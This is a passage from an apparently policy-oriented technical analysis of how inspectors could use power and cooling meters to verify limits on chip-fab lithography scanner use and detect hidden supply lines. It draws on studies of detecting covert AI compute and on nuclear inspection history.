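Suppose that on days when the operator is honest, an EUV machine's average power differs from the prediction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8.6 kW. That is 1 percent of the machine's baseline and corresponds to 119 passes a day. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at three standard deviations has a 0.135 percent chance of going off on an honest day. That works out to one false alarm about every two years for a single scanner, and about 49 a year, or nearly one a week, for a fab with 100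 scanners.

At that threshold, a host that hid 356 passes a day would trigger the alarm on only half of days, because random error would push the reading below the threshold as often as above it. The host would have to hide about 550 passes a day, or 10 percent of capacity, for the inspector to have a 95 percent chance of catching it on a given day.

Adding up the discrepancies over a month makes smaller violations detectable. With 30 independent days, the standard deviation of the daily average falls by a factor of about 5.5. The inspector would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting about 100 hidden passes a day, and the 100 scanners would produce only one or two false alarms a year. But by the end of the month, the host could have made 3,000 hidden passes, enough for 150 wafers and 6,000 AI chips under the earlier assumptions. An inspector could run both tests, using the daily one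 to catch large violations quickly and the monthly one to catch small, persistent ones.

Real scanners would probably produce more false alarms than a normal distribution predicts, because a long repair or an unusual batch of test exposures could raise the load for days. The inspector would need a way to resolve an alarm, such as asking for maintenance records or measuring the baseline again. If the host correctly attributed most alarms to repairs, inspectors might stop taking them seriously.

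The monthly test also does not correct a steady error. If the inspector's baseline is 43 kW too high, the host can hide 590 passes a day for as long as the error lasts, and more data will make the inspector more confident in the wrong answer.

### What a perfect meter would leave uncertain

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines this problem in more detail for data centres. In its scenario, an operator declares how much computation its AI chips performed, and a verifier checks the claim with a power meter. The paper calculates how much extra computation the operator could hide, assuming that the meter is perfect and the declared work really ran.

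The answer depends on two limits. The first is energy. A calculation can take more or less energy depending on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, and the meter reveals none of these. The verifier has to accept any reading that an honest operator could have produced with the most expensive version of the declared work. A cheating operator runs the cheapest version instead, keeps the chip's overhead as low as possible, and spends the saved energy on hidden work:

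hidden work ≤ [(*r*high − *r*low) × *D* + Δ*E*₀] / *r*hidden

Here *D* is the declared number of operations, and *r*high and *r*low are the most and least energy each one might take. Δ*E*₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and *r*hidden is the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation. The second limit is time, since the hidden work has to fit into the part of the period the declared work leaves free. The true maximum is the smaller of the two limits.

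Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation and the overhead power on Nvidia A100 chips. Even when the verifier knew the number format, a declared operation could take from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden one could take as little as 0.51. The overhead could vary by 41 watts. In the worst case, the operator could hide 1.16 times as much computation as the chip could do in the whole period using the declared format. This ratio can exceed one because the hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast.

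That is an upper limit, since a real chip might not reach all the favourable extremes at once. To see how much of it a cheater could use in practice, the researchers ran honest and dishonest workloads that consumed nearly the same energy. With a threshold of three standard deviations, they hid 41% of the chip's capacity.

Further information or assumptions bring the upper limit down:

- If the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own chips and measure the energy, the limit falls to 0.34. This requires knowing the operator's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. Without it, the limit stays at about 1.
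- If the hidden work must resemble two AI workloads that the researchers tested, it falls to 0.071, because useful calculations take more energy than the cheapest possible ones.
- If the chip must also be in active use throughout, which narrows the range of its overhead, it falls to 0.059.

All the measurements come from one chip model and its built-in energy counter, so the numbers would differ for other chips or counters. Even in the tightest case, about 70 percent of the remaining uncertainty comes from uncertainty about the overhead.

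### Does the same limit apply to scanners?

The same argument applies to scanners if we substitute wafer passes for operations and the scanner's baseline for the chip's overhead. The energy per pass varies with the dose of light and with the number and arrangement of fields on the wafer.

The range should be much narrower than for a chip. A host can't cut the dose freely, because the light-sensitive film needs a minimum amount of light to form the pattern. Exposing only part of a wafer saves energy but also produces fewer chips. In the A100 tests, switching to a simpler number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of about 13, and scanners have no equivalent of that switch.

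To estimate the effect, suppose an NXE:3800E could honestly run at anything from 180 to 230 wafers an hour, depending on the dose. At a constant 400 kW contrast, the extra energy per pass would range from 1.74 to 2.22 kWh, a spread of 28 percent. Let *s* be this spread as a fraction of the lowest value, and *b* the amount by which the host can secretly lower the baseline, divided by the load contrast. If hidden passes run at the full 230 an hour, the largest share of capacity the host can hide is

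(*s* + *b*) / (1 + *s*).

The table applies this formula to four levels of knowledge. The meter is perfect in every case.

| What the inspector knows | Largest hidden share of capacity | Passes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline to within 5%, dose unknown | 30% | 1,660 |
| Baseline to within 1%, dose unknown | 23% | 1,290 |
| Baseline to within 5%, energy per pass to within 2% | 12.5% | 690 |
| Baseline to within 1%, energy per pass to within 2% | 4% | 220 |

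The throughput range is an assumption, so the exact percentages matter less than the comparison between rows. Without information about the dose, improving the baseline helps only a little. The inspector therefore needs the host to declare a recipe for each layer, and must then check some of those declarations.

Checking a declared recipe should be easier than repeating a calculation in a data centre, where the verifier uses different chips from the operator's and this adds error. A scanner inspector can ask the host to run the recipe on the same scanner, through the same meter, and count the wafers. The host could still switch recipes after the inspector leaves, but a recipe that changed the dose much would need a different film or produce worse chips.

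An inspector enforcing a cap on all wafer passes also needs less trust in the declaration than Kimpson and colleagues assume. Those researchers need to know that the declared work ran, because otherwise the operator could run something else in its place. Under a cap on total passes, replacing a declared pass with a secret one doesn't change the count. That substitution would matter if the agreement limited only AI chips.

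The scanner's main disadvantage is that its baseline is large and adjustable. All four rows assume that the drive laser switches off whenever the machine has no wafers to expose. If the host leaves the laser on, the load contrast might fall from 400 kW to a few tens of kilowatts, with most of the remaining contrast coming from the moving stages. With a contrast of 40 kW, the baseline would be 1,220 kW, and a 5 percent error in the baseline would be 61 kW, which is more than the difference between exposing and waiting. The inspector would then have to look for signs of exposure in how the load varies from second to second.

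## Can the pattern of the load show wafers being exposed?

A scanner repeats the same movements for every wafer, so its load may rise and fall at the pace of production. If a meter takes readings fast enough to follow that rhythm, an inspector can count wafers without knowing the baseline load. This should work best on immersion scanners, because their lasers use most of their energy to make pulses. An EUV scanner's drive laser probably draws steady power, which leaves only the much smaller variation from the moving stages. A clear rhythm is good evidence of exposures, but a flat load is weak evidence that the scanner is idle, because a host could cheaply smooth out the variation in either type of scanner.

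### Wafer and field rhythms

An NXE:3800E running at 230 wafers an hour starts a new wafer every 15.7 seconds. According to Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*, ASML executive Teun van Gogh says customers could process about 330 an hour by the end of the decade, or one every 10.9 seconds. The fastest immersion scanners already work at that pace.

Within each wafer, there is a faster rhythm as the scanner exposes one field after another. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) specifies the NXE:3800E's throughput for a wafer with 96 full fields, which allows about 0.16 seconds per field. The actual time is slightly shorter because the machine also needs time to change wafers.

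A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to detect a rhythm. With fewer, the readings can show a slower rhythm that isn't there. About ten readings per cycle would show the shape of each cycle.

| Rhythm | Length of one cycle | Minimum sampling | Sampling for ten readings per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 230 an hour | 15.7 s | One reading every 7.8 s | One every 1.6 s |
| Wafers at 330 an hour | 10.9 s | One reading every 5.5 s | One every 1.1 s |
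| Fields at 230 wafers an hour | 0.16 s | 12 readings a second | 61 a second |
| Fields at 330 wafers an hour | 0.11 s | 18 readings a second | 88 a second |

One reading a second is enough to follow individual wafers. A billing meter that records energy every 15 minutes would average 57 wafers together and show no rhythm. Individual fields are harder to follow because a meter normally calculates power over at least one full cycle of the mains supply. At 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), that allows at most 50 readings a second, or six to eight per field.

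Counting wafers from the rhythm of the load would avoid the worst problem with total energy, which is the uncertain baseline. If the host secretly lowered the baseline, the rhythm would stay the same and the count would still be correct.

The inspector would have to look for a range of rhythms, since the time per wafer depends on the dose. A scanner that slows from 230 to 180 wafers an hour takes 20 seconds per wafer instead of 15.7.

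### Does the drive laser pause between exposures?

An EUV scanner needs light only while it is exposing a field. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* (Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, 2018) gives a typical scanner duty cycle of 60 percent, presumably the share of time that the scanner uses light. If this still holds at 230 wafers an hour, each exposure lasts about 0.10 seconds, followed by a gap of up to 0.07 seconds. If the drive laser switched off in every gap, the rhythm in the load would be unmistakable, because the laser draws at least 400 kW.

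ASML's patents suggest that the laser keeps running between exposures. *Method for LPP Drive Laser Output During EUV Non-Output Periods* (Partlo, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2019), the European counterpart of the American patent on maintaining the laser's output, describes how this works. The laser keeps firing between fields to hold the optics at a steady temperature, but a controller delays each pulse by about half the time between tin droplets, so the pulses miss the droplets and produce no EUV light. The same method covers longer gaps, such as wafer changes.

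ASML's *Method of timing laser beam pulses to regulate extreme ultraviolet light dosing* gives another reason to keep the laser on. Older designs controlled the light by switching the laser's radio-frequency power. Newer designs, with a seed laser and amplifiers, cannot produce enough stable EUV light immediately after the power comes on, so the patent leaves the power on and controls the dose by making some pulses miss their target. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es describe ASML's move to seeded amplifiers. TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* says its amplifier for EUV machines is based on continuous-wave technology, which is designed to run without interruption.

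This is fairly good but indirect evidence of a steady load. Both sources are patents, which describe designs, and neither reports the power drawn from the mains. Both also allow for some variation. ASML's timing method includes short off periods between bursts of about two seconds, and Partlo and colleagues mention adjusting the radio-frequency pulses to correct the dose. An inspector could settle the question by recording the power supplied to the laser for a few minutes during production.

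If the load is steady, a fast meter on the drive laser would show when sleep mode is on, but not whether the scanner is exposing wafers or waiting with the laser running. The inspector would have to look for that difference in the supply to the scanner body.

### How strong is the signal from the stages?

Mikroniek (2026), a Dutch precision-engineering journal, reports accelerations of more than 100 metres per second squared in ASML's positioning systems. The mask stage has to stop and reverse for every field, so it is a likely source of a rhythm in the load.

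A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. The pattern on the mask is four times as large as its image on the wafer, so a 33-millimetre field requires the mask to travel 132 millimetres. Doing this in 0.10 seconds requires a speed of about 1.35 metres a second. If the moving part weighs 50 kg, which is only an assumption, then:

- its energy of motion is ½ × 50 × 1.35² ≈ 46 joules
- the peak power needed to accelerate it is 50 × 100 × 1.35 ≈ 7 kW, for about a hundredth of a second.

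The wafer stage and motor losses would add to this, but the variation is probably still a few kilowatts or tens of kilowatts, against a total of roughly 910 kW for an EUV system. A separate meter on the scanner body would make the variation easier to detect.

An immersion scanner should produce a much stronger signal, because its laser's power draw should roughly follow the number of pulses and fall when the laser stops between fields or wafers. As an illustration, if the laser draws 50 kW while firing and 10 kW while paused, the 40 kW swing is a quarter of a 160 kW scanner's load. The swing would disappear if the operator kept the laser firing behind a closed shutter.

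### What power supplies smooth away

Power supplies store energy, so they don't pass every change in load on to the mains. A 10-millifarad capacitor charged to 600 volts holds 1,800 joules. It could provide the 46 joules for one movement of the mask stage while its voltage fell by 1.3 percent. The supply would then replace that energy gradually, and the meter would register a small, blurred rise instead of a 7 kW spike.

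A simple filter shows how this affects each rhythm. The share of a swing that reaches the meter is

1 / √(1 + (2π*f*τ)²),

where *f* is the number of cycles per second and τ, the time constant, is roughly the time over which the supply evens out changes. For an NXE:3800E at full speed, this gives:

| Time constant | Share of the wafer rhythm left | Share of the field rhythm left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 99.9% | 25% |
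| 1 s | 93% | 2.6% |
| 10 s | 24% | 0.3% |

Ordinary power supplies could therefore smooth out the load changes from individual fields but not those from whole wafers. An inspector would need to record a particular scanner's load during production to find out how much it is smoothed.

Even a weak wafer rhythm can become clear over time. Suppose the load of an EUV scanner dips by 10 kW for two seconds whenever it changes wafers. The main component of this pattern has an amplitude, *A*, of about 2.5 kW. If other equipment makes the one-second readings vary randomly with a standard deviation, σ, of 10 kW, the strength of the rhythm relative to the average noise at its frequency is

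*nA*² / 4σ²,

where *n* is the number of readings. After an hour, this ratio is about 56, so the rhythm would be obvious even though most individual dips would be lost in the noise. The inspector could work out the number of wafers from the length of the run and its pace.

This assumes a steady pace and noise that is independent from one second to the next. A pump or heater that switched on and off every 15 seconds could produce a similar rhythm, so the inspector would also need to record the load when no wafers are being exposed.

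### Evidence from AI data centres

Engineers can already infer which household appliances are on from changes in the main electricity meter's readings, a technique called non-intrusive load monitoring. Recognising a machine's activity is harder if its operator is trying to hide it. The most relevant recent tests involve AI chips, so they provide evidence about methods for reading power traces but not about how clear a scanner's signal would be.

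Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try to detect training in a facility declared to run only inference, the use of trained models. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so the facility's power has a rhythm. Its pace drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so their detector divides each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and finds the slowly changing rhythm that fits them best.

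On simulated power data, this detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1 percent of recordings. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98 percent of runs when the pace was constant, but only 23 percent when the pace varied by 0.4 Hz.

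A meter that met this minimum would take about 31 readings per wafer on an NXE:3800E, which is more than enough to pick out individual wafers but too few to pick out individual fields. Within a batch of identical wafers, a scanner's pace should also be steadier than that of AI training, though the detector's ability to follow changes in pace would help when the host switches between layers.

The researchers then tried eight disguises, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the detector still caught at least 95 percent of recordings. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and, in its strongest form, hid 73 percent of five-minute recordings. But over a full day the detector caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way, and the operator needed 93 percent more computing to train the model equally well.

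Scanner operators have no obvious equivalent of that disguise, because they can't freely change the dose or the number of fields. They could add random pauses, but pauses averaging half the normal time per wafer would cut throughput from 230 to 153 wafers an hour. In the simulations, pauses that made training take 2.6 times as long hid only 24 percent of recordings.

The study's main weakness is that its power traces came from a model, which assumed that power supplies passed the load to the meter unchanged. The researchers also warn that other periodic work would trigger the detector.

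For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity at about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different. This approach suits an inspector who cannot predict every form of cheating.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second samples containing hidden training with each of the five disguises Kimpson tried. In a continuous test, it found all 188 short episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 100 scanners produced false alarms that often, inspectors would have to investigate about 270 a day.

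These results come from one chip running one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. This matters because disguises lowered detection in earlier studies that Kimpson summarises. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, but one disguise reduced detection to between 48 and 88 percent until they added a second test. Rahman and Tajdari achieved 98 percent using the chips' own sensors, but their worst result under disguise was 43 percent.

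### How a host could disguise exposures

A host could remove the wafer rhythm from the meter readings by connecting a small energy store between the meter and the scanner. The store would charge during each wafer change and discharge during exposure. To smooth out the 10 kW dips in the EUV example, it would need to hold about 17 kilojoules, or 5 watt-hours, which is less than 1 percent of the energy in a car battery. An immersion scanner with a 40 kW swing would need about 19 watt-hours. The host would also need power electronics rated for the swing, and would lose some energy in every cycle.

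A fast-switching heater would be even simpler. If it drew 10 kW during each two-second dip, it would add 1.3 kW to the average load. That is about 0.14 percent of an EUV system's power, too little for an ordinary meter to detect reliably.

These tricks hide the load's rhythm but not the total energy used. An energy store charged through the same meter only changes when the meter records that energy. To hide the drive laser's 400 kW through an eight-hour shift, the store would have to hold 3,200 kWh, and the host would still have to recharge it. Flattening the load therefore helps a host most when the inspector already expects a high reading, for example while the scanner is supposedly waiting with its laser on.

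Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest putting a meter between the energy store and the equipment it supplies, or on the store itself, because the rhythm would appear in the store's charging and discharging. An inspector could check a scanner for added storage and seal the power cabinets, but the capacitors in the scanner's own power supplies would remain. Measuring beyond them would require sensors on the motor cables, which a host might reasonably object to.

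An agreement could also specify that a high, flat load counts as possible production. A host that wanted to prove it had exposed no wafers would then have to switch the laser off or let an inspector watch. Without this rule, the host would have a strong incentive to flatten the load.

If the cap excluded test exposures, a host could also pass off production as calibration. Fast readings would show only how the exposures were grouped in time. Ten wafers followed by a long pause would suggest a test, while hundreds in a row would suggest production. The host could imitate tests by waiting ten minutes after every ten wafers, but this would reduce an NXE:3800E's output to about 48 wafers an hour.

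### Checking the log to the second

Fast readings are more useful if the inspector also has the host's exposure log. The inspector can then average the load readings from around the start of each logged wafer. If the logged times are correct, any regular dip lines up and remains in the average, while unrelated noise shrinks. Averaging over 230 wafers, about an hour of scanner output, reduces random noise by a factor of 15.

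The rhythm of the load could reveal a host that logs fewer wafers than it exposes. If the log shows 207 wafers in an hour, they should be about 17.4 seconds apart. A rhythm of 15.7 seconds would suggest that the scanner had exposed 230. The 23 missing wafers are 10 percent of capacity, and a host could hide them from a total-energy check by claiming that each layer needed a higher dose. To pass both checks, the host would have to flatten the load or slow the scanner down. The inspector would also learn more about the fab's business from timing this precise.

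### Witnessed reference runs

The inspector first needs to know what load pattern each activity produces on that scanner. With the inspector present, the host could park the stages with the laser on, move them without a wafer, run normal calibration, and expose wafers at several doses. Recording the load separately for each activity would show whether exposure produces a usable repeating pattern and whether any other activity produces a similar one.

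A host could corrupt these recordings by secretly cycling the stages or exposing wafers while the inspector records a supposedly idle scanner. The detector would then learn to accept that pattern. Kimpson added just 18 samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every sample of the best-disguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work. A scanner inspector would therefore have to confirm that the stages are still and no wafers are inside.

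Recordings from one visit are also not enough. When Kimpson recorded permitted work in a single short session, the detector flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should therefore spread each set of recordings over several days.

Kimpson also recommends testing the detector with known examples of prohibited work. For a scanner, the inspector could ask the host to expose a few wafers without telling the analysts, then see whether they notice. The test should include slow layers and short batches, because a detector that catches hours of full-speed production might still miss ten wafers exposed between repairs. If the analysts miss a test, inspectors should find out whether the signal is too weak or the host has started smoothing it.

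## Could a host hide a second supply line?

A host could try to run a scanner on electricity and cooling water that bypass the sealed meters. Such a bypass would be hard to hide for an EUV machine, which needs about a megawatt of electricity and nearly as much cooling. It would be easier to hide for an immersion scanner, which needs at most about 160 kW. One ordinary cable can carry that much, and a large fab already contains hundreds of similar cables. To find a hidden line that small, inspectors would have to combine meters at the machine with physical inspection and a comparison of power readings across the fab.

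### What the host would have to supply

If the host has declared a scanner shut down, the sealed meters must read close to zero, and the hidden supply has to power and cool the whole machine. If the host has declared it idle, the meters must show a believable idle load. In that case, the host could move the scanner to the hidden supply and connect a decoy load to the metered supply.

To imitate an EUV machine in sleep mode, the decoy would have to draw about 510 kW around the clock and put its heat into the scanner's metered cooling water. Heater banks like the ones electricians use to test generators could do this. But while the scanner exposed wafers at about 910 kW, the fab would have to supply and cool about 1,420 kW in total for a machine the host had declared to be using 510 kW.

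The host could more cheaply leave most of the scanner on its metered supply and move only the equipment that draws more power during exposure to a hidden line. On an EUV machine, the hidden line would carry about 400 kW for the drive laser, and the sealed meters would keep showing a machine in sleep mode. On an immersion scanner, it would carry the excimer laser, which probably draws less than 70 kW. The stages would still cause small swings in the metered load, but the host could smooth them with a small energy store.

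The host would need a cable, a breaker and a way to switch the equipment between supplies. A scanner that loses power may take hours or days to restart, so the host would have to switch during maintenance or install equipment that switches without interrupting the power. If the inspector also meters the cooling water, the host would also need a second set of pipes and valves, and somewhere to send the heat.

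### Cables and pipes

The current in a three-phase supply is

*I* = *P* / (√3 × *V* × *PF*),

where *P* is the power, *V* the voltage and *PF* the power factor, which measures how effectively the current delivers useful power. The table uses 400 volts and a power factor of 0.95. The pipe sizes assume that the cooling water removes all the heat, warms by 10 °C and flows at 2 metres a second.

| Hidden load | Current | Cooling water | Inner diameter of pipe | Share of a 100 MW fab |
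|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole EUV machine, 1 MW | 1,520 A | 1,430 litres/min | 12 cm | 1% |
| EUV drive laser, 400 kW | 610 A | 570 litres/min | 8 cm | 0.4% |
| Whole immersion scanner, 160 kW | 240 A | 230 litres/min | 5 cm | 0.16% |
| Immersion laser, 70 kW | 110 A | 100 litres/min | 3 cm | 0.07% |

By common cable ratings, the EUV scanner would need three or four cables, each about 7 cm thick, and a breaker in its own large cabinet. The immersion scanner could run on one cable 4 to 5 cm thick, with a breaker the size of a thick book. A 100 MW fab uses as much power as 625 immersion scanners, and its sub-fab is full of cables and pipes for pumps, exhaust treatment and power cabinets. One more 5 cm pipe or cable would hardly stand out there. Three or four parallel cables and a pair of 12 cm pipes leading to one machine would be much easier to notice, although they would not be unusual either.

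The host could use thinner cables by raising the voltage. At 11,000 volts, 1 MW requires only about 55 amps, which a single cable can carry. But it would then have to hide a transformer weighing several tonnes near the scanner.

Iraq buried a far larger supply in the 1980s. Its Tarmiya plant enriched uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses large magnets and a great deal of electricity. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), describe a 30,000-volt underground line that fed the plant from a substation several kilometres away. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the site had no visible electrical capacity, and inspectors discovered the line only later. The transformers were harder to explain, and once inspectors were on the ground, the amount of power and the layout of the main building helped them work out the plant's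 purpose. A large power supply would not reveal an extra scanner in a fab in the same way, because the fab's declared equipment already needs a large supply.

### Getting rid of the heat

The host's easiest option is to connect the hidden pipes to the fab's own chilled-water mains. A 100 MW fab already removes nearly 100 MW of heat, so an EUV machine would add about 1 percent to that load and an immersion scanner less than 0.2 percent. Normal weather changes would affect the cooling plant far more.

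A separate chiller would avoid the mains but would be easier to find. If it used 1 kW of electricity to move 3 kW of heat, the host would have to hide another 330 kW of electrical load for an EUV machine, or about 50 kW for an immersion scanner. The chiller would also need outdoor air or a cooling tower. A tower that removed 1 MW by evaporation would use about 35 tonnes of water a day, while one for an immersion scanner would use less than 6. An EUV-sized unit on a roof might show up in satellite images, but a unit for one immersion scanner could pass for ordinary air conditioning.

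### Generators and batteries

Fabs keep generators and batteries for power cuts, and a host could use them to supply a scanner without drawing on the grid at that moment. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so an EUV machine running at 910 kW would need about 5,500 litres a day, and an immersion scanner just under 1,000. A 50,000-litre tank would run the EUV machine for nine days or the immersion scanner for about seven weeks. Inspectors should meter the generators' output and check fuel deliveries, because the host could otherwise describe the generators' running hours as tests.

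A battery system that could power 10 MW of equipment for five minutes would hold about 830 kWh, enough to run an immersion scanner for five hours or an EUV machine for 55 minutes. The host would then have to recharge it, and a meter at the site boundary would record that energy even if the scanner's own meters did not.

A host could bypass the boundary meter by charging batteries elsewhere and bringing them in by truck. A container-sized 4 MWh battery would run an immersion scanner for about a day but an EUV machine for less than four and a half hours. One delivery a day might pass as ordinary traffic, but a single EUV machine would need five or six, which would be much harder to explain.

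### Staff who keep quiet

Electricians and pipefitters would have to install the hidden supply, and the people who run the scanner and monitor the fab's utilities would probably notice it. ASML's engineers might see it too, if they still serviced the machine. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but not certain to work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

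Iraq kept that number down by telling people only what they needed to know. *EMIS Procurement*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, describes how Iraq told the Yugoslav company that built Tarmiya that the site would make heavy military equipment. The designs never left the Iraqi client's offices, and the builders could not re-enter a building after handing it over, so they never saw the enrichment machines. A fab could similarly tell an electrician that a new cable was for a pump, but hiding the cable's purpose from the scanner's operators would be much harder.

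The secret eventually got out. During the first inspection after the 1991 Gulf War, a defector left Iraq and claimed to have worked on the project as an electrical engineer. Davis and Kay say that this testimony made the sites much easier to understand. People also often expose ordinary electricity theft. Parshall reports British figures from 2013 in which tip-offs, police and similar sources provided 24 percent of five suppliers' theft leads, meter readers provided another 26 percent, and data analysis provided only 8 percent.

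### Meters at the machine's own terminals

A hidden line has to join the circuit between the meter and the scanner. If the meter is at a distribution board, the host may have tens of metres of cable and several junction boxes in which to connect it. Moving the meter to the scanner's terminals removes most of those places. The host would then have to make the connection inside the machine, where a mistake could damage equipment worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

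The most useful place for a meter is at the drive laser's power supplies on an EUV machine, or where power enters the excimer laser on an immersion scanner. An inspector would also need to seal any unused power inlets and check that no other cable enters the cabinets. Adding meters means more work inside live equipment, which the host or manufacturer may resist. The meters are also useful only if the host cannot tamper with them.

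If the host powered a laser through a hidden cable, the heat meter would still show the laser's extra heat. The host would therefore have to supply hidden cooling as well, which would give the inspector a second connection to find.

### Drawings and 3D scans

Nuclear inspectors have long checked buildings and pipework as well as the material inside them. Under the IAEA's design information verification, a state gives the agency a plant's design, and inspectors compare it with what they find on site and return during the plant's life to look for changes. *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* lists difficulties that would also arise at a fab, including the large amount of data, the complexity of the plant and the operator's concern for proprietary information.

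An inspector could start with the fab's wiring and piping diagrams and follow every cable and pipe from the scanner back to its source. Industrial drawings are often out of date, so the first inspection would probably find many harmless differences. Correcting the drawings would still be worthwhile, because the host would then have to explain any later difference. The host should also have to declare any change before making it.

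Laser scanning can speed up the repeat checks. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, by Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, describes a system that builds a three-dimensional model of a room, compares it with a later scan and marks whatever has moved or appeared. Building a model accurate to within millimetres takes a few minutes. The inspector chooses how large a change to flag and doesn't have to put the instrument back in the same place for the later scan.

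Inspectors have used 3D laser scanning for more than ten years at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent nuclear fuel. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) explains that they record each new section of tunnel with a precise stationary scanner, then check it later with a faster mobile one. A sub-fab would be harder to check than a tunnel. Its pipes and cabinets hide one another, so inspectors would need scans from many positions, and fabs often move equipment for legitimate reasons.

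A laser scan with millimetre accuracy should easily detect a new 5 cm pipe in an open space. It might miss a cable of the same thickness, which could lie beneath others in a tray. The host might not need a new cable at all. If a spare one already ran past the lithography scanner, the host could connect both ends inside closed cabinets, where a laser scan would not detect the change. Scans are therefore better evidence about pipes than about cables, and inspectors would still have to open cabinets and trace circuits by hand.

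Other instruments could help find hidden cables and pipes. Jung and colleagues describe an infrared camera that can distinguish temperatures 0.1 °C apart and sometimes reveal pipework through a wall. Heavily loaded cables warm up, so the camera might also pick out a supposedly spare cable, but only while it was carrying hundreds of amps.

Ground-penetrating radar can find objects under a floor. It reaches up to 15 metres in dry material such as concrete, but sometimes less than a metre in wet or clay soil. Steel reinforcement in the concrete also produces reflections, so inspectors would want to record the floor before the host could alter it. According to FAS, Iraq laid fresh concrete at Tarmiya to hide traces of the machinery it had removed.

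### Surprise inspections

A host that knows when inspectors are coming can disconnect the hidden supply before they arrive. The connectors that event companies use for temporary power carry several hundred amps and can be unplugged by hand, so the host could remove an immersion scanner's hidden cable in minutes. Fixed pipes and the large cables that supply an EUV scanner would take much longer to remove.

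The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant on 21 January 2023 found pipework connecting two groups of centrifuges differently from the way Iran had declared. Iran told them it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. The agency demanded an updated declaration and checked the new design on 25 January.

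In the five days before the IAEA discovered the change at Fordow, an immersion scanner running at 275 wafers an hour could have made 33,000 passes, enough for about 330 finished wafers at 100 passes each. Inspectors might therefore need to return the day after a visit, or even the same day, so that the host never knows when it is safe to start. The IAEA had earlier noted that one of the two groups at Fordow had modified pipes that made it easier to reconnect. In a fab, inspectors should treat unexplained transfer switches, spare breakers and capped pipe branches near a scanner as similar warnings.

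A surprise inspection is of little use if the host can delay inspectors at the gate. Davis and Kay recount that in June 1991 Iraq refused a team entry to a military site where the inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving. When Iraq let them in three days later, the site was empty. A few days later, a team arrived at another site without notice. Iraq again refused entry, but inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving from the back. The inspectors eventually photographed the convoy, which was carrying equipment from the secret enrichment programme. An agreement for scanners should therefore set a maximum delay and treat a longer one as a violation.

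Repeated visits may be less effective than they appear. If each visit had an independent 50 percent chance of finding a hidden line, five visits would have a 97 percent chance of finding it. Parshall makes a similar calculation for hidden AI hardware, but warns that failures at the same site are likely to be correlated, because something well hidden from one inspection is probably well hidden from the next. Inspectors should therefore examine different things each time, such as different cabinets.

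### Comparing the fab's power readings

An energy balance compares the power entering part of the electrical network with the sum of the readings from all the meters downstream. If the difference is larger than the normal losses in cables and transformers, the network may be supplying something that none of those meters records. An inspector can make this comparison without knowing where a hidden cable runs.

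The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site used about 20 to 40 kW, far less than an immersion scanner uses, and that as many as 4,000 sites were stealing power at the peak. BC Hydro eventually compared readings from about 9,000 measuring points with those from customers' meters, then sent crews to investigate discrepancies. It reduced theft by more than 80 percent.

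The energy balances account for only part of the reduction in theft. BC Hydro attributes the reduction to its whole smart-meter programme, and theft had already been falling for about two years when the utility began adding the grid devices in late 2014. Also, the growers did not control the utility's network, whereas a scanner's host would control nearly every cable inside the fab.

If a fab draws 100 MW, a 0.2 percent error in the meter at the site boundary is 200 kW. That is less than an EUV machine's load but more than an immersion scanner's. The table gives the ratio of each hidden load to the 0.2 percent error at three levels of the network. A ratio below 1 means the meter error alone could conceal the load.

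| Level of the network | Meter error | Whole EUV machine (910 kW) | EUV drive laser (400 kW) | Immersion scanner (160 kW) | Immersion laser (70 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary, 100 MW | 200 kW | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Area substation, 10 MW | 20 kW | 46 | 20 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Switchboard, 1 MW | 2 kW | 455 | 200 | 80 | 35 |

The real margin at the boundary would be smaller, because the current transformers and all the meters below it also have errors. Suppose the fab has 400 lower-level meters, each measuring 250 kW and accurate to within 0.5 percent. If they all read high by the maximum, they would together conceal 500 kW. If the errors were independent, the typical total error would be at most about 25 kW.

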